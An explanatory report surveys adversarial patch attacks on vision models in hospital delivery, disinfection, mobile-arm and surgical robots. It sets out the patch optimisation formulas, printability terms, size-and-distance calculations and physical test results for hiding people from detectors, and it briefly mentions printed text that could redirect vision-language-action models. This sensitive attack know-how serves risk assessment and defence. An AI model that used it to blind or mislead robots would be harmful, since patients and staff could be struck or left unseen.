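# Adversarial patch attacks on camera-guided hospital robots and the risks to patients

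## What is an adversarial patch, and which hospital robots could see one?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to a limited area, that someone has optimised to make a vision model give a wrong output. The model is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers have fitted to example images. It turns a camera image into a label, a set of boxes around people and objects, or a movement. Researchers first tested patches on programs that classify photographs. Hospitals have reason to consider them because some of their robots now navigate by camera in corridors where anyone can put up a piece of paper.

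In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot is travelling from the pharmacy to a ward. A nurse stands in the corridor with her back to it, beside a sheet with a blotchy coloured pattern taped to the wall. The robot's object detector (a model that marks and names the objects in an image) draws a box around her labelled "person" until the sheet comes into view. The box then disappears, and the software plans a path as though nobody were there. Whether she is harmed depends on the robot's other equipment, especially whether it has a laser scanner.

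This scenario follows a published idea. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) suggests that one well-made sign on a pavement could stop a self-driving car from detecting pedestrians, other cars and street signs, without anyone touching those objects. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) had expected a weaker effect, in which a detector would mislabel the patch but still detect everything else correctly. The nurse would go undetected only if the stronger effect holds.

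### Why a small region can decide the output

A vision model receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image 240 pixels wide and 240 high has 172,800 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies small neighbourhoods of these numbers by its fitted weights and adds up the products, which gives high values wherever there is, for example, a vertical edge. Each subsequent layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. Later layers respond to textures and then to parts of things, such as a wheel or an ear. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the model's output. An object detector scores many regions of the image in this way. A learned policy, a network that turns camera images directly into robot movements, outputs numbers that control the motors instead of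 scores for possible answers.

With this arithmetic, one region of the picture can raise a score enough to outweigh everything else. Ordinary objects seldom do this because they haven't been tuned to a particular network's weights, as a patch has. A computer with access to the model can work out which small colour change to each pixel of the patch raises the wrong answer's score, make those changes, and repeat.

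Brown and colleagues also give a reason related to training. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct when an image classifier is trained, so the network learns to look for the most salient item. They believe that a patch exploits this by being far more salient than any real object, but they did not test this explanation separately. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes the same effect after a repeat of the attack on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A computer-inserted disc 5% the size of the picture drew the model's attention away from the remaining pixels.

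### The toaster sticker of 2017

Before 2017, most work on fooling vision models used changes that people would not notice. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* dates the discovery of this technique to 2014, when researchers made a classifier label a series of very different pictures as ostriches by altering their pixels imperceptibly. Researchers later fooled models with physical objects. One group 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle, and another made glasses that fooled face recognition, but only when worn by the person they were designed for.

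Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. They wanted a single pattern that would work in any scene, so they trained it on many photographs with its position, size and rotation varied at random (the next section explains how this works for a moving camera). In their best-known demonstration, a classifier called VGG16 labeled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

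The paper used a printed patch and is rightly considered the origin of the field, but nearly all its measurements are digital. For each patch size, the team digitally inserted the pattern at random places in 400 test photographs and counted how often the model classified the image as a toaster. They tested patches computed with full access to the models under attack, and a patch computed on four models and tested on a fifth. Both kinds did far better than the control, a picture of a toaster. For the printed sticker, they reported a demonstration but no success rate. They also tried the sticker on a commercial phone app whose model they had not used. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the image. They had not adjusted the colours for printing, which may explain part of the weakness. They advised readers who wanted to try the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees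 of upright.

The team also made the pattern resemble a tie-dye design, cut it to the shape of a peace sign, and found that it kept much of its effect. They remark that people who notice such a patch may take it for art. Hospital corridors already have posters, direction signs and children's drawings on the walls, so a visible patch may not stand out.

### What an attacker has to reach

How much a hospital can learn from an experiment depends on what the attacker knew about the model and where the attacker had to be. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has access to the model's internals and black-box if not. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, classes both the toaster sticker and LaVAN, a digital-only attack from about the same time, as white-box. It also names a later black-box method, PatchAttack, which builds patches by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial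 and error. A black-box attacker may also compute a patch on a model they own and hope that it works on the target. When a patch made on one model works on a different one, this is called transfer, and the phone app is an early example of weak transfer.

The evidence on adversarial patches can be judged by where the patch exists. At one end of the scale, the robot's own camera films a patch printed on paper. The attacker needs a printer, a pattern computed beforehand and a spot the robot will pass, but no password or physical contact with the robot. Visitors, patients and staff all have access to such spots in a corridor.

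For an overlaid patch, the experimenter digitally inserts the pattern into the images from a real robot's camera. The robot's mistakes are then physical movements, but the test leaves out the effects of ink, glare and viewing angle on a printed patch. A simulated patch is even less realistic, because the experimenter adds it to a simulator's scene or images and never prints it. A successful attack in simulation reveals a weakness in the model, but not whether a printed patch could exploit it. Most of the 2017 tests digitally inserted patches into stock photographs and involved no robot.

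In an example from NVIDIA's article, a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words, was shown a red traffic light and asked "should I stop or go?" It answered "stop". The attack, which had full access to the model, then adjusted pixels across the whole picture in 20 small steps. After four steps, "stop" still outscored "go" by 13.1 to 11.8, but after eight, "go" led by 13.25 to 9.1. The same method could also make the model answer "eject", a word that designers of a traffic system would not have planned for. A second version changed only the pixels inside a white square, to imitate a sticker. NVIDIA's article says that patches made this way would probably fail as physical stickers, because their placement would have to be exact to the pixel. Training patches against random shifts, rotations and changes of brightness makes them sturdier. A digital attack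 that succeeds without such training is therefore poor evidence that a printed patch would work.

The video-stream attack, at the far end of the scale, changes image data between the camera and the model. It can alter every pixel by amounts too small for a person to see, and it needs no object in the room. The attacker does need a way into the network or the robot's software, such as an ordinary security flaw like those made public in delivery-robot software in 2022. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack in a laboratory in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*. They assume an attacker who has information about the policy and can alter the video, but does not send commands to the robot or modify its controller. They chose subtle changes over visible patches because a surgeon watches the same picture and would notice a patch. An intruder with that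 much access to a hospital's systems might well have simpler ways to do damage, and the results are of little use for judging what a visitor could do with a printed patch.

A printed instruction falls outside this order. It is readable text placed in view to influence a robot whose model reads words. The attacker needs the same access as for a printed patch but no computation, since a marker pen would do. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, a learned policy that also takes instructions in ordinary language, might act on words that it sees, but an object detector that knows only a list of object names cannot follow a sentence.

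### The robots now in hospitals

A printed patch can affect a robot only if the robot has a camera that can see the patch, a learned model that processes the camera's images, and some link from the model's output to the robot's actions. Hospital robots differ in all three respects, and their makers publish more about payload and battery life than about how the software uses the images.

Delivery robots are the oldest group. UNC Health Care's *The TUG robots are coming* (2018) records that its hospitals had used Aethon's TUG robots in the laboratory since 2008 and were about to enlarge the fleet in stages to 18. A case study from Intel, which supplied the cameras, explains that later TUGs detect and steer around obstacles using depth cameras, which measure how far away each point is. Software that only checks for solid obstacles doesn't need to identify them, so a flat pattern on a wall would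 be much less useful to an attacker than it would be against a detector that looks for people. Aethon's *T3 and T3XL* describes the company's current, heavier model, which hauls carts of up to 1,000 pounds through the same hallways as staff. It has "3D sensors" and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance) on its sides, which Aethon says "power new and improved AI-based navigation". Aethon does not say what the AI decides, or whether it uses camera pictures, laser measurements or both.

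A robot with laser scanners also needs cameras because the scanners detect objects only in a single horizontal plane, according to MiR's *General safety precautions*, written for a mobile base that other companies can build on. The scanners are the base's only safety-rated sensors, meaning that the maker built and tested them to a functional-safety standard. At any other height, only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors have a chance of detecting an obstacle. The scanners' plane crosses a standing person's legs but may miss an arm hanging over the side of a stretcher.

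Disinfection robots carry lamps that emit UV-C, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills microbes and can severely injure skin and eyes, so the important decision is whether anyone is in the room. On the older self-driving model described in UVD Robots' *User Manual UVD Robot Model B* (2019), people and simple devices handle that decision. Staff work through a checklist, press a button on the robot, leave within about eight seconds and hang a tablet on the closed door. The tablet sends the robot a signal every few milliseconds, and the lamps go off if the door moves or the signal stops. By default, a timer ends the session after at most 30 minutes. The manual lists two laser scanners and describes no camera for detecting people. The reseller RobotLAB says the newer Model C has 3D cameras for navigation, and motion and safety sensors that turn off the lamps when someone enters. *Sample chapter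 on disinfectant robot*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that newer designs from UVD and another maker detect people with infrared sensors. Neither description makes clear whether a learned model interprets any of these signals. According to Blue Ocean Robotics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the UVD robot is registered in the United States as a pesticide device and not as a medical device. A hospital should therefore not expect a medical-device file that would answer the question.

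Many ultraviolet disinfection robots do not drive themselves, so a patch on a poster could not steer them. University Health's *Germ-Zapping Robots Use Powerful, Pulsed UV Light to Improve Patient Safety* describes how an operator rolls the machine into a cleaned room, programs it and clears everyone out. Swearingen describes the same routine at a Texas hospital with a Xenex robot, which has motion detectors in case someone has stayed behind. Slides that Xenex submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration show a push button to start its LightStrike+ model, a motion-detecting cone at the entrance and a second cone outside the room for stopping the cycle. Xenex, which has a commercial interest in the claim, also argues that self-driving rivals need an operator present while the lamps are on. The Model B manual from UVD Robots describes a looser routine, in which staff can do other work once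 disinfection is under way.

Learned software has advanced fastest in mobile robots with arms. Moxi, from Diligent Robotics, fetches supplies, medicines and laboratory samples. Diligent Robotics (2025) reported that it was in over 25 American hospitals and had made more than 1.25 million deliveries. Descriptions of its sensors vary with the version. IEEE Spectrum's *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals* lists a lidar and a depth camera in the head, while *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, a later summary of press reports, lists a forward-facing camera, rear-facing lidar and sound. Hospitals are no more specific. Providence's *Improving patient care through robotic automation* mentions machine learning and "an array of sensors".

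Moxi 2.0, the successor to the first Moxi, is the strongest candidate in this survey for a robot that a patch could mislead. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), it began to reach hospitals in August 2026 with upgraded cameras and a learned "Robotic World Model" meant to improve navigation and task completion. Diligent says that the first Moxi often had to move conservatively and that the new one can move with more confidence. The company also announced in 2025 that it was developing an end-to-end action model, which would be a learned policy in the terms used here. None of this proves that a patch could mislead Moxi 2.0. Diligent has named a lidar-processing tool among the parts it builds on, so the learned navigation may rely on laser measurements that a printed patch would hardly change. Diligent has not disclosed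 how much the robot relies on its cameras or what happens when camera and laser data disagree.

The available evidence on monitoring robots comes from prototypes. Kalaivanan, Balasubramanian and Muthukumaraswamy (2025), in *AI Enhanced Multi-Robotic Systems for inpatient care and Diagnostic support*, built a small corridor robot that uses infrared sensors to follow a line on the floor and an AI camera to check whether a person is standing or has fallen. The camera does not steer the robot, but its output can affect whether help comes, particularly for a patient who is not wearing the system's sensors. The team tested the robot in a mock hospital and on themselves, without patients. Sorokoletova and Iocchi (2024), in *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning*, worked on a bedside robot intended for a hospital in Rome, so far only in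 simulation. Its planner predicts the paths of the two nearest moving people and keeps extra distance from people who are standing still. When no people are detected, it plans only the robot's own path and reacts to obstacles as they appear. If the robot tracked people with a camera, a patch that hid someone from the tracker would presumably leave the planner in this simpler mode. For commercial telepresence robots, which let a doctor see and talk to a patient through a screen on wheels, searches found no manufacturer's account of which decisions depend on the cameras.

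Surgical robots are the most numerous and, for now, the least exposed to a patch. Jin and colleagues count over 11,000 da Vinci systems worldwide and more than 20 million procedures by the end of 2025. A surgeon steers the da Vinci from a console. The camera inside the patient provides the surgeon's view but does not control the robot's movements. Researchers are training models to take over repetitive parts of an operation, such as passing a needle, under a surgeon's supervision, but these models are still in the laboratory.

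In the table, "not disclosed" means that the maker's published description does not cover the point, and "not established" means that no reliable account of it was found.

| Type of robot | What the camera decides | Other sensors | Who supervises | Does learned vision affect movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: TUG (Intel) and T3 (Aethon) | TUG: where obstacles are. T3: not disclosed | T3: side lidar and unspecified "3D sensors" | Aethon's remote command centre steps in when it detects problems | T3: possibly; the camera's part in its "AI-based navigation" is not disclosed |
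| Self-driving ultraviolet: Model B (UVD Robots) and Model C (RobotLAB) | B: no camera function described. C: helps to recognise obstacles | B: two laser scanners, movement sensor in the door tablet. C: laser scanners, motion sensors | B: staff clear the room and start the lamps from outside. C: not established | B: none described. C: not established |
| Staff-placed ultraviolet: LightStrike+ (Xenex) | Not established | Motion-detecting cone at the entrance | An operator, with a stop control outside the room | No; staff move it |
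| Mobile robot with arm: Moxi 2.0 (The Robot Report) | Not disclosed in detail | "Expanded sensor suite", not itemised | Staff use it for deliveries; any remote supervision is not disclosed | Learned navigation, yes; the camera's share is not disclosed |
| Monitoring prototype (Kalaivanan and colleagues) | Who a patient is and whether someone has fallen | Infrared line sensors, wheel encoders, wearable sensors | Staff receive alerts | Not the steering; a detected fall can set off a task |
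| Bedside prototype (Sorokoletova and Iocchi) | Not established; a separate module tracks people | Not established | Not established; simulation only | People-tracking shapes the path; whether it uses a camera is not established |
| Telepresence | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Surgical: da Vinci (Jin and colleagues) | Nothing about steering; it gives the surgeon a view | Sensing of the arms' joint positions | The surgeon, who steers throughout | No in clinical use; yes for learned policies in the laboratory |

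## How is a printed patch made to work in front of a moving camera?

A robot that drives past a poster films it from a new distance and angle in every frame, in light that changes along the corridor. To make a printed patch that works for more than a few frames, the attacker optimizes it over many randomly altered views, a method called expectation over transformation. The patch then keeps working under the kinds of change included in the optimization, up to limits that several groups have measured with real cameras.

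### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method, and Brown and colleagues used a variant of it for the toaster sticker. In general form, the attacker looks for the patch

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ L( f( A(p, x, t) ), y ) ]

where:

- p is the patch, a grid of colour values that the attacker can change, and p̂ is the best one.
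- x is a picture of a scene, drawn at random from a large collection.
- t is a random set of changes to the patch, such as its position, angle, size and brightness.
- A(p, x, t) is the picture that results from altering the patch by t and pasting it into x.
- f is the vision model, and y is the correct output for the scene.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y.
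- E is the expected value, which the computer estimates by averaging over many draws of x and t.

The computer starts with a patch of random colours, draws a batch of scenes and changes, and runs the model on the results. It then works backwards through the model to find how each pixel of the patch should change to raise the average loss. The model's weights stay fixed. The computer adjusts the patch slightly and repeats the cycle with new draws, so the pattern does not come to depend on one particular view. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer puts that answer in place of y and minimises the loss instead.

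Athalye and colleagues tested the method on whole objects. They photographed their 3D-printed turtle from 100 viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in only 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. They also found that an object must differ more visibly from the original to keep fooling the classifier across a wider range of changes. A patch can already take any colour, so tolerating more changes mostly requires a larger patch. Brown and colleagues needed a much larger patch to fool an unfamiliar model in any scene and position than other researchers had needed for a single known image.

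Printing causes further losses, because a printer cannot produce every colour on a screen and a camera blurs fine speckle. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, dealt with both problems by adding two penalties, which they took from earlier work on glasses that fool face recognition. In the notation above, the attacker now maximises

E[ L( f( A(p, x, t) ), y ) ] − αN(p) − βV(p)

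N(p), the non-printability score, is Σ min |a − k|, the sum of the distances between each pixel colour a in the patch and the nearest colour k that a common printer can produce. V(p), the total variation, is Σ √((a − b)² + (a − c)²), where b and c are the colours of the pixels beside and below the pixel with colour a. It is high for speckle and low for smooth areas. The attacker sets the weights α and β by trial and error to balance the strength of the attack against how well the patch prints.

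No set of random changes reproduces a real corridor exactly. *AdvScene* (2026) still describes viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing flaws and sensor noise as a central challenge for physical attacks.

### Hiding, inventing, relabelling and shifting

The loss used to optimise the patch determines what kind of mistake it causes. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attacks that hide an object, add one that does not exist, or change an object's label. A patch can also make a detector draw an object's box in the wrong place. In a hospital corridor, a robot might plan a path through a nurse it failed to detect or stop for a trolley that isn't there. It might give a nurse labelled "chair" less room than it would give a person, or steer around the wrong spot because the nurse's box is misplaced.

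Hiding an object from a detector and changing its label involve similar mathematics. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, gives each candidate region one score for containing any object and another for each label. Patches that lowered the first score hid people best. In digital tests, the detector still found 26% of them, compared with 78% when the patch lowered only the score for "person". Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One of these patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled the patch as one.

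### Why detectors needed a different objective

The toaster patch does not work on object detectors. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) digitally inserted it into a picture, and Faster R-CNN, a common detector, still found every object. A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so a patch only has to change that answer. Faster R-CNN first proposes about 20,000 regions that might contain something and then classifies them, so a patch that changes the answer for its own region does not affect the others.

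DPatch therefore attacks the boxes' positions and labels together. In the untargeted version, the computer maximises the detector's combined error on the true boxes and labels. In the targeted version, it minimises the error on a false answer in which the image contains only one object, located exactly where the patch is and carrying a label the attacker chooses. To produce that answer, the detector has to treat every other region as background. A patch in the corner can thus make the detector miss a person elsewhere in the picture, which is the stronger effect that the nurse example requires.

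Liu and colleagues measured the damage in mean average precision (mAP), a score that falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. A 20-by-20-pixel patch aimed at the label "tv" cut Faster R-CNN's score from 75.1% to 0.98%. For the untargeted patch, the score is 0% in the paper's text but 2.9% in its table. They inserted all of these patches digitally and did not print or film any of them.

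A detector's mean average precision (mAP) can fall almost to zero while it still detects people, because a box usually counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show pictures in which a patch broke one person's box into several pieces or shrank it to the upper body. The mAP dropped almost to zero, but no person went completely undetected, and a vehicle would still have had a box to brake for. They propose counting an attack as successful only if no box touches the person at all. This is a more useful measure of whether a patch hides a person from a hospital robot, but most published figures, including those for DPatch, do not use it.

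### How many pixels a sheet of paper covers

A patch can influence the model only through the pixels it occupies, which depend on its size and its distance from the camera. A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree horizontal field of view has a focal length of 320 / tan 45° = 320 pixels (half the image width divided by the tangent of half the angle). An object of width w that faces this camera at distance d appears 320 × w / d pixels wide. Many models shrink the image before processing it, in this example to a width of 224 pixels. The table compares an A4 sheet (0.21 m wide) with an A0 poster (0.84 m wide).

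| Distance | A4 in the camera image | A4 after shrinking | A0 in the camera image | A0 after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 67 pixels | 24 pixels | 269 pixels | 94 pixels |
| 2 m | 34 pixels | 12 pixels | 134 pixels | 47 pixels |
| 5 m | 13 pixels | 5 pixels | 54 pixels | 19 pixels |

At 5 m, the A4 pattern is reduced to five columns of colour, which preserve little of what the attacker computed. At 2 m, the sheet fills about 0.5% of a picture 480 pixels high. The digital disc that distracted classifiers in the ImageNet test described earlier covered 5% of the picture, and the sheet would have to be about 65 cm from the camera to cover as much. An A4 patch is therefore mainly a short-range threat to a camera like this one, while a poster could work from several metres away. A short-range patch can still be dangerous, because a robot makes its last decisions about a person at close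 range. But if the robot's software keeps track of people it detected from further away, a patch that takes effect at 2 m may come too late to hide them.

A higher-resolution camera doesn't change these numbers if the model's input stays the same size. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, the sheet would cover 67 pixels at 2 m, but the software would shrink that to the same 12 pixels. A model that processes larger images receives more detail from the pattern, but this doesn't always help the attacker. Cao and colleagues report that patches computed on images of about 600 pixels perform poorly on images of 1,200 or more, in which people take up a smaller part of the scene.

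Shrinking also mixes the colours of neighbouring pixels and removes fine detail first. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) therefore built patches from larger areas of uniform colour. In digital tests, their best patch reduced a person detector's average precision to 16%, compared with 25% for the pattern of Thys and colleagues.

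### What weakens a printed patch

The most direct measurements come from *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), in which Schack, Petrovic and Saukh printed patches on ordinary paper, placed them in a fixed indoor scene with a cup, a plant, a tennis racket and a few other objects, and filmed the scene with webcams. Their main patch could be placed anywhere in the picture. The detector was YOLOv3, and they had full access to its internals. They repeated the tests digitally for comparison.

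- **Size.** They varied the width of the patch from 10% to 30% of the image, and larger patches suppressed more detections. In the worked example above, an A4 sheet would reach 10% of the image width at about 1 m.
- **Distance from the target.** In digital tests with the tennis racket, the patch lost its effect when its edge was more than about 400 pixels from the racket's box.
- **Rotation.** The printed patch tolerated tilts of up to 40 degrees, whether sideways or up and down, but only about 20 degrees of rotation in its own plane.
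- **Brightness.** When the image became so bright that parts of it turned pure white, the detector did as well as it did with no patch. Dimmer light made little difference.
- **Hue.** The patch failed under coloured light between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta.

The digital copies predicted the last two effects poorly. Changing the brightness had no effect on the digital patch. In one coloured-light test, the detector scored 0.40 with the printed patch in view and 0.14 when the researchers imitated the same light digitally, a gap of about 64%. Studies that only simulate lighting can therefore overstate a printed patch's effect. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure time, which limits the overexposure result. If a robot's camera adjusts its exposure, light from a sunny window might wash out the patch less often.

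Other tests also found that patches weaken with distance and in brighter light, though less consistently. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) filmed a printed patch with a phone and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 m. Brighter light also weakened the attack. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a printed patch worn by a person worked best at 1 to 1.5 m. Bagley and colleagues showed their patches on a screen, which they attached to life-sized cardboard figures and filmed from 2 to 9 m. The effect generally faded with distance, but it jumped sharply at some positions and sometimes persisted at angles of 45 degrees. Because the results vary this much, one successful or failed trial is weak evidence of whether a patch would work in a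 particular corridor.

### Wrist cameras and three-dimensional objects

Many robot arms carry a camera on the wrist, so the viewpoint changes whenever the arm moves. A flat patch seen from the side appears as a narrow, distorted strip. An attacker can avoid this by covering a solid object with an adversarial pattern, since a fairly large part of the object's surface is visible from any direction.

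In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to compare an adversarial pattern on a mustard bottle with one on the top of a thin, flat block. A learned policy had to guide a gripper to a soup can. The attacker had full access to the policy and used the same optimisation for both patterns. When the camera viewed the flat pattern within 10 degrees of head-on, the pattern drew the gripper to itself in 73% of trials. Between 70 and 90 degrees, this fell to 11%. For the bottle, the rate fell from 78% to 34% over the same range.

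The attack on the soup-can policy also had to work at different distances, because coarse shapes remain visible from afar while fine detail matters close up. Lee and colleagues optimised the pattern first for distant views and then for near ones, which worked better than mixing all distances from the start (80% against 74%). They then made patterned cubes and cylinders and placed them in front of a real Fetch robot with a wrist camera. In 30 trials per object in each of two settings, the patterned objects drew the gripper 50% to 73% of the time. Rapidly changing light reduced this to 37% in one of the settings.

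The attacker must leave a solid object where the robot works, and a strange box on a medication counter is more likely to attract attention than a sheet on a noticeboard.

### Where the attacker puts the pattern

A worn patch moves with the person and stays close to the target in the picture, which suits an attack that hides the wearer. Thys and colleagues held a printed card of about 40 by 40 cm in front of the body. They had optimised the patch only at the centre of the person, and in their digital tests the attack usually failed when the patch was off centre. They showed the printed version on video but gave no success rate for it. To endanger someone else with a worn patch, the attacker would have to get that person to wear it.

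An attacker can use a patch on a wall without the victim's cooperation, but a robot driving alongside the wall sees the patch at a steep angle. If the robot has a forward-facing camera with a 90-degree view, a poster on the wall is in the picture only while it lies within 45 degrees of straight ahead, and it is then turned at least 45 degrees away from the camera. This is true in a corridor of any width, and it exceeds the 40 degrees that the patch of Schack and colleagues tolerated. An attacker could include steeper angles in the optimisation, but this would weaken the patch somewhat. The camera gets a far better view of patches on surfaces that face an approaching robot, such as doors and the end walls of corridors, so staff who check for unfamiliar posters should start there.

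A patch on or beside an object can be much smaller if it only has to hide that object. In tests by Schack and colleagues, 7 cm squares were enough to markedly reduce the detector's confidence for most of the objects, but the tennis racket needed an 11 cm square.

A sticker on the lens avoids the problems of distance and angle because it moves with the camera and affects every frame. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues printed eight blurred, coloured ovals on a piece of transparent film about 15 by 8 mm, computed to hide stop signs without hiding other objects. They stuck the film to a webcam and filmed driving videos on a computer screen. The detector missed 42% of the stop signs and 22% of the other objects. With randomly chosen ovals, it missed 21% and 19%, so about half of the effect on stop signs and nearly all of the effect on other objects came from simply having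 spots on the lens. The attacker has to touch the robot's camera, perhaps before delivery, and a routine lens check could reveal the film.

### What the attacker has to know about the model

The optimisation above needs white-box access because the computer works backwards through the network at every step. Nearly all the strong results in this section depend on this access. Modas and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers who know only part of the system, such as the network's design but not its fitted weights.

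An attacker with black-box access can submit images, read the detector's scores and improve the patch by trial and error. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists an earlier method of this kind that used up to 110,000 queries and had no physical test. A visitor could hardly show a hospital robot that many images or read its scores, so the attack is realistic only for someone who has the robot's software or a similar unit to experiment on.

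A patch made to fool one detector may not transfer to another. DPatch transferred almost perfectly in digital tests, where a patch made on YOLO reduced the score of Faster R-CNN to 1.7%. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and Schack and colleagues describe theirs as not transferable. Digital tests by Bagley and colleagues suggest that transfer depends heavily on the target model. Their best patch, made on YOLOv2, left that model with an average precision of 16%. A small version of the newer YOLOv5 kept 34%, and the largest version kept 78%, not far below the 88% it scored with a patch of random noise. In physical tests on models other than YOLOv2, the results were too weak to report.

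A hospital robot is therefore most exposed if it runs a model that anyone can download, such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, because an attacker could compute a white-box patch at home and test it on a similar camera. It is not known whether any of the hospital robots described earlier uses such a model, and a manufacturer that starts from one may retrain it on its own images, which would make the attack grey-box. A hospital can ask the manufacturer which model the robot runs, how much it differs from the published version and what size of image it processes.

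## What do printed patches and signs do to robots that move around a building?

Printed patches have hidden people and goods from cameras indoors, and printed signs have changed the driving commands a model issued for a small robotic vehicle. None of the teams discussed below measured how often a patch or sign made a real robot hit something. Most used fixed cameras, photographs or simulators, so their results show how the software fails but not what the whole robot would do.

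### Hiding people from a detector

According to *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training detectors to resist patches, Thys and colleagues were the first to make a printable patch that hides people from detectors. When the team digitally pasted their best patch onto photographs, YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered versions. With a square of random noise instead, it found 87%. Covering part of the person therefore accounts for about 13 points of the 74-point loss, and the patch's computed pattern accounts for the other 61.

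The team was thinking of intruders who want to get past a security camera. They named fall detection for elderly people as a use where attacks are unlikely and ordinary accuracy tests are therefore good enough. This is a guess about attackers' motives. A fall detector built on the same kind of model would still have the same weakness, which could matter for a robot like the fall-checking prototype described earlier.

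In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter placed the patch away from the objects it was meant to hide. In their digital tests, the patch took up 19% to 29% of the picture's width and could lie anywhere in it. At the confidence threshold normally used for live video, YOLOv3's mean average precision fell from 40.9% to 7.2%. People still had the highest score of any kind of object, at 23%, so the detector still found some of them.

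Lee and Kolter also found that DPatch, an earlier attack on object detectors by Liu and colleagues, allowed colour values outside the range an image can hold, so nobody could display or print the patch. When Lee and Kolter kept the values within that range, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's score only to 26.8%. The original DPatch's near-zero scores are therefore a poor guide to what a printed patch can do.

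They printed their own patch on ordinary paper and filmed it with a webcam, but gave no success rates. The patch hid moving objects as long as it stayed still in the picture, but a poster always moves in the picture from a driving robot. It worked less well on distant objects and failed on those the detector was most confident about. The poster would also have to be close. With the 640-pixel camera from the earlier example, an A0 sheet fills 19% to 29% of the picture's width only at about 2.2 to 1.5 m.

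YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 date from 2016 and 2018, so these figures don't measure how current software performs. Attacks have also advanced since then. *PBCAT* describes clothing with a repeating pattern that works from various viewing angles, and camouflage-like outfits that can hide the wearer from state-of-the-art detectors. The 2026 printed patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* was also worn. In all of these attacks, the person being hidden wears the pattern, which suits an intruder better than someone who wants a robot to run into a nurse.

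### Printed patches in a mock shop

The test that came closest to an indoor public space used a laboratory shelf set up like one in an unstaffed shop. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) mounted a webcam at the shelf and used YOLOv5 to recognise the goods, as an automatic checkout would. They trained one detector on 21 kinds of snack and another on 10 kinds of fruit, then stocked the shelf with real snacks and realistic model fruit.

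The team computed patches with full access to the detectors, printed them in two sizes, and filmed them in bright and dim light, from the front and from the side. They tested each combination of object and patch over 150 consecutive frames. As a control, they covered the objects with random noise, and the detector was wrong in only four of 150 frames for the snack and two for the fruit.

| Effect of the patch | Snacks, digital | Snacks, printed | Fruit, digital | Fruit, printed |
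|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides an object | 91% | 69% | 95% | 78% |
| Makes the detector report an object that isn't there | 35% | 24% | 48% | 45% |
| Changes an object's label to one the attacker chose | 18% | 10% | 23% | 10% |

The figures for digital patches cover the whole test set and show the better of two patches. The figures for printed patches are averages over five objects and, when the attacker wanted a particular label, also over five target labels.

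Hiding an object is the easiest of these effects because the patch only has to lower the detector's confidence in what is there. To change the label, the patch must also raise the score of one particular wrong label from near zero. Printed patches that failed to do this often hid the object anyway. Success also varied widely around the averages, depending on the label: some labels never appeared, while a few appeared for most of the objects. An attacker who wanted a robot to stop for a trolley that isn't there would first have to find out whether that detector can easily be made to report "trolley". In the digital tests, a patch on bare background produced a false box only about the size of the patch. A sheet of paper on a wall might therefore make a robot detect a small phantom obstacle, but probably not one the size of a person.

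For a robot, how long a failure lasts matters as much as how often it happens, because the robot's software processes many frames before it reaches an obstacle. If the patch hid the object in 69.1% of frames and each frame were independent, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames would be 0.691¹⁰, or about 2.5%. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so misses probably come in long runs and the real figure would be higher. Na and colleagues report averages but not the length of these runs, which a robot designer would need to know. Their camera also stayed still, whereas a robot's camera moves as it drives.

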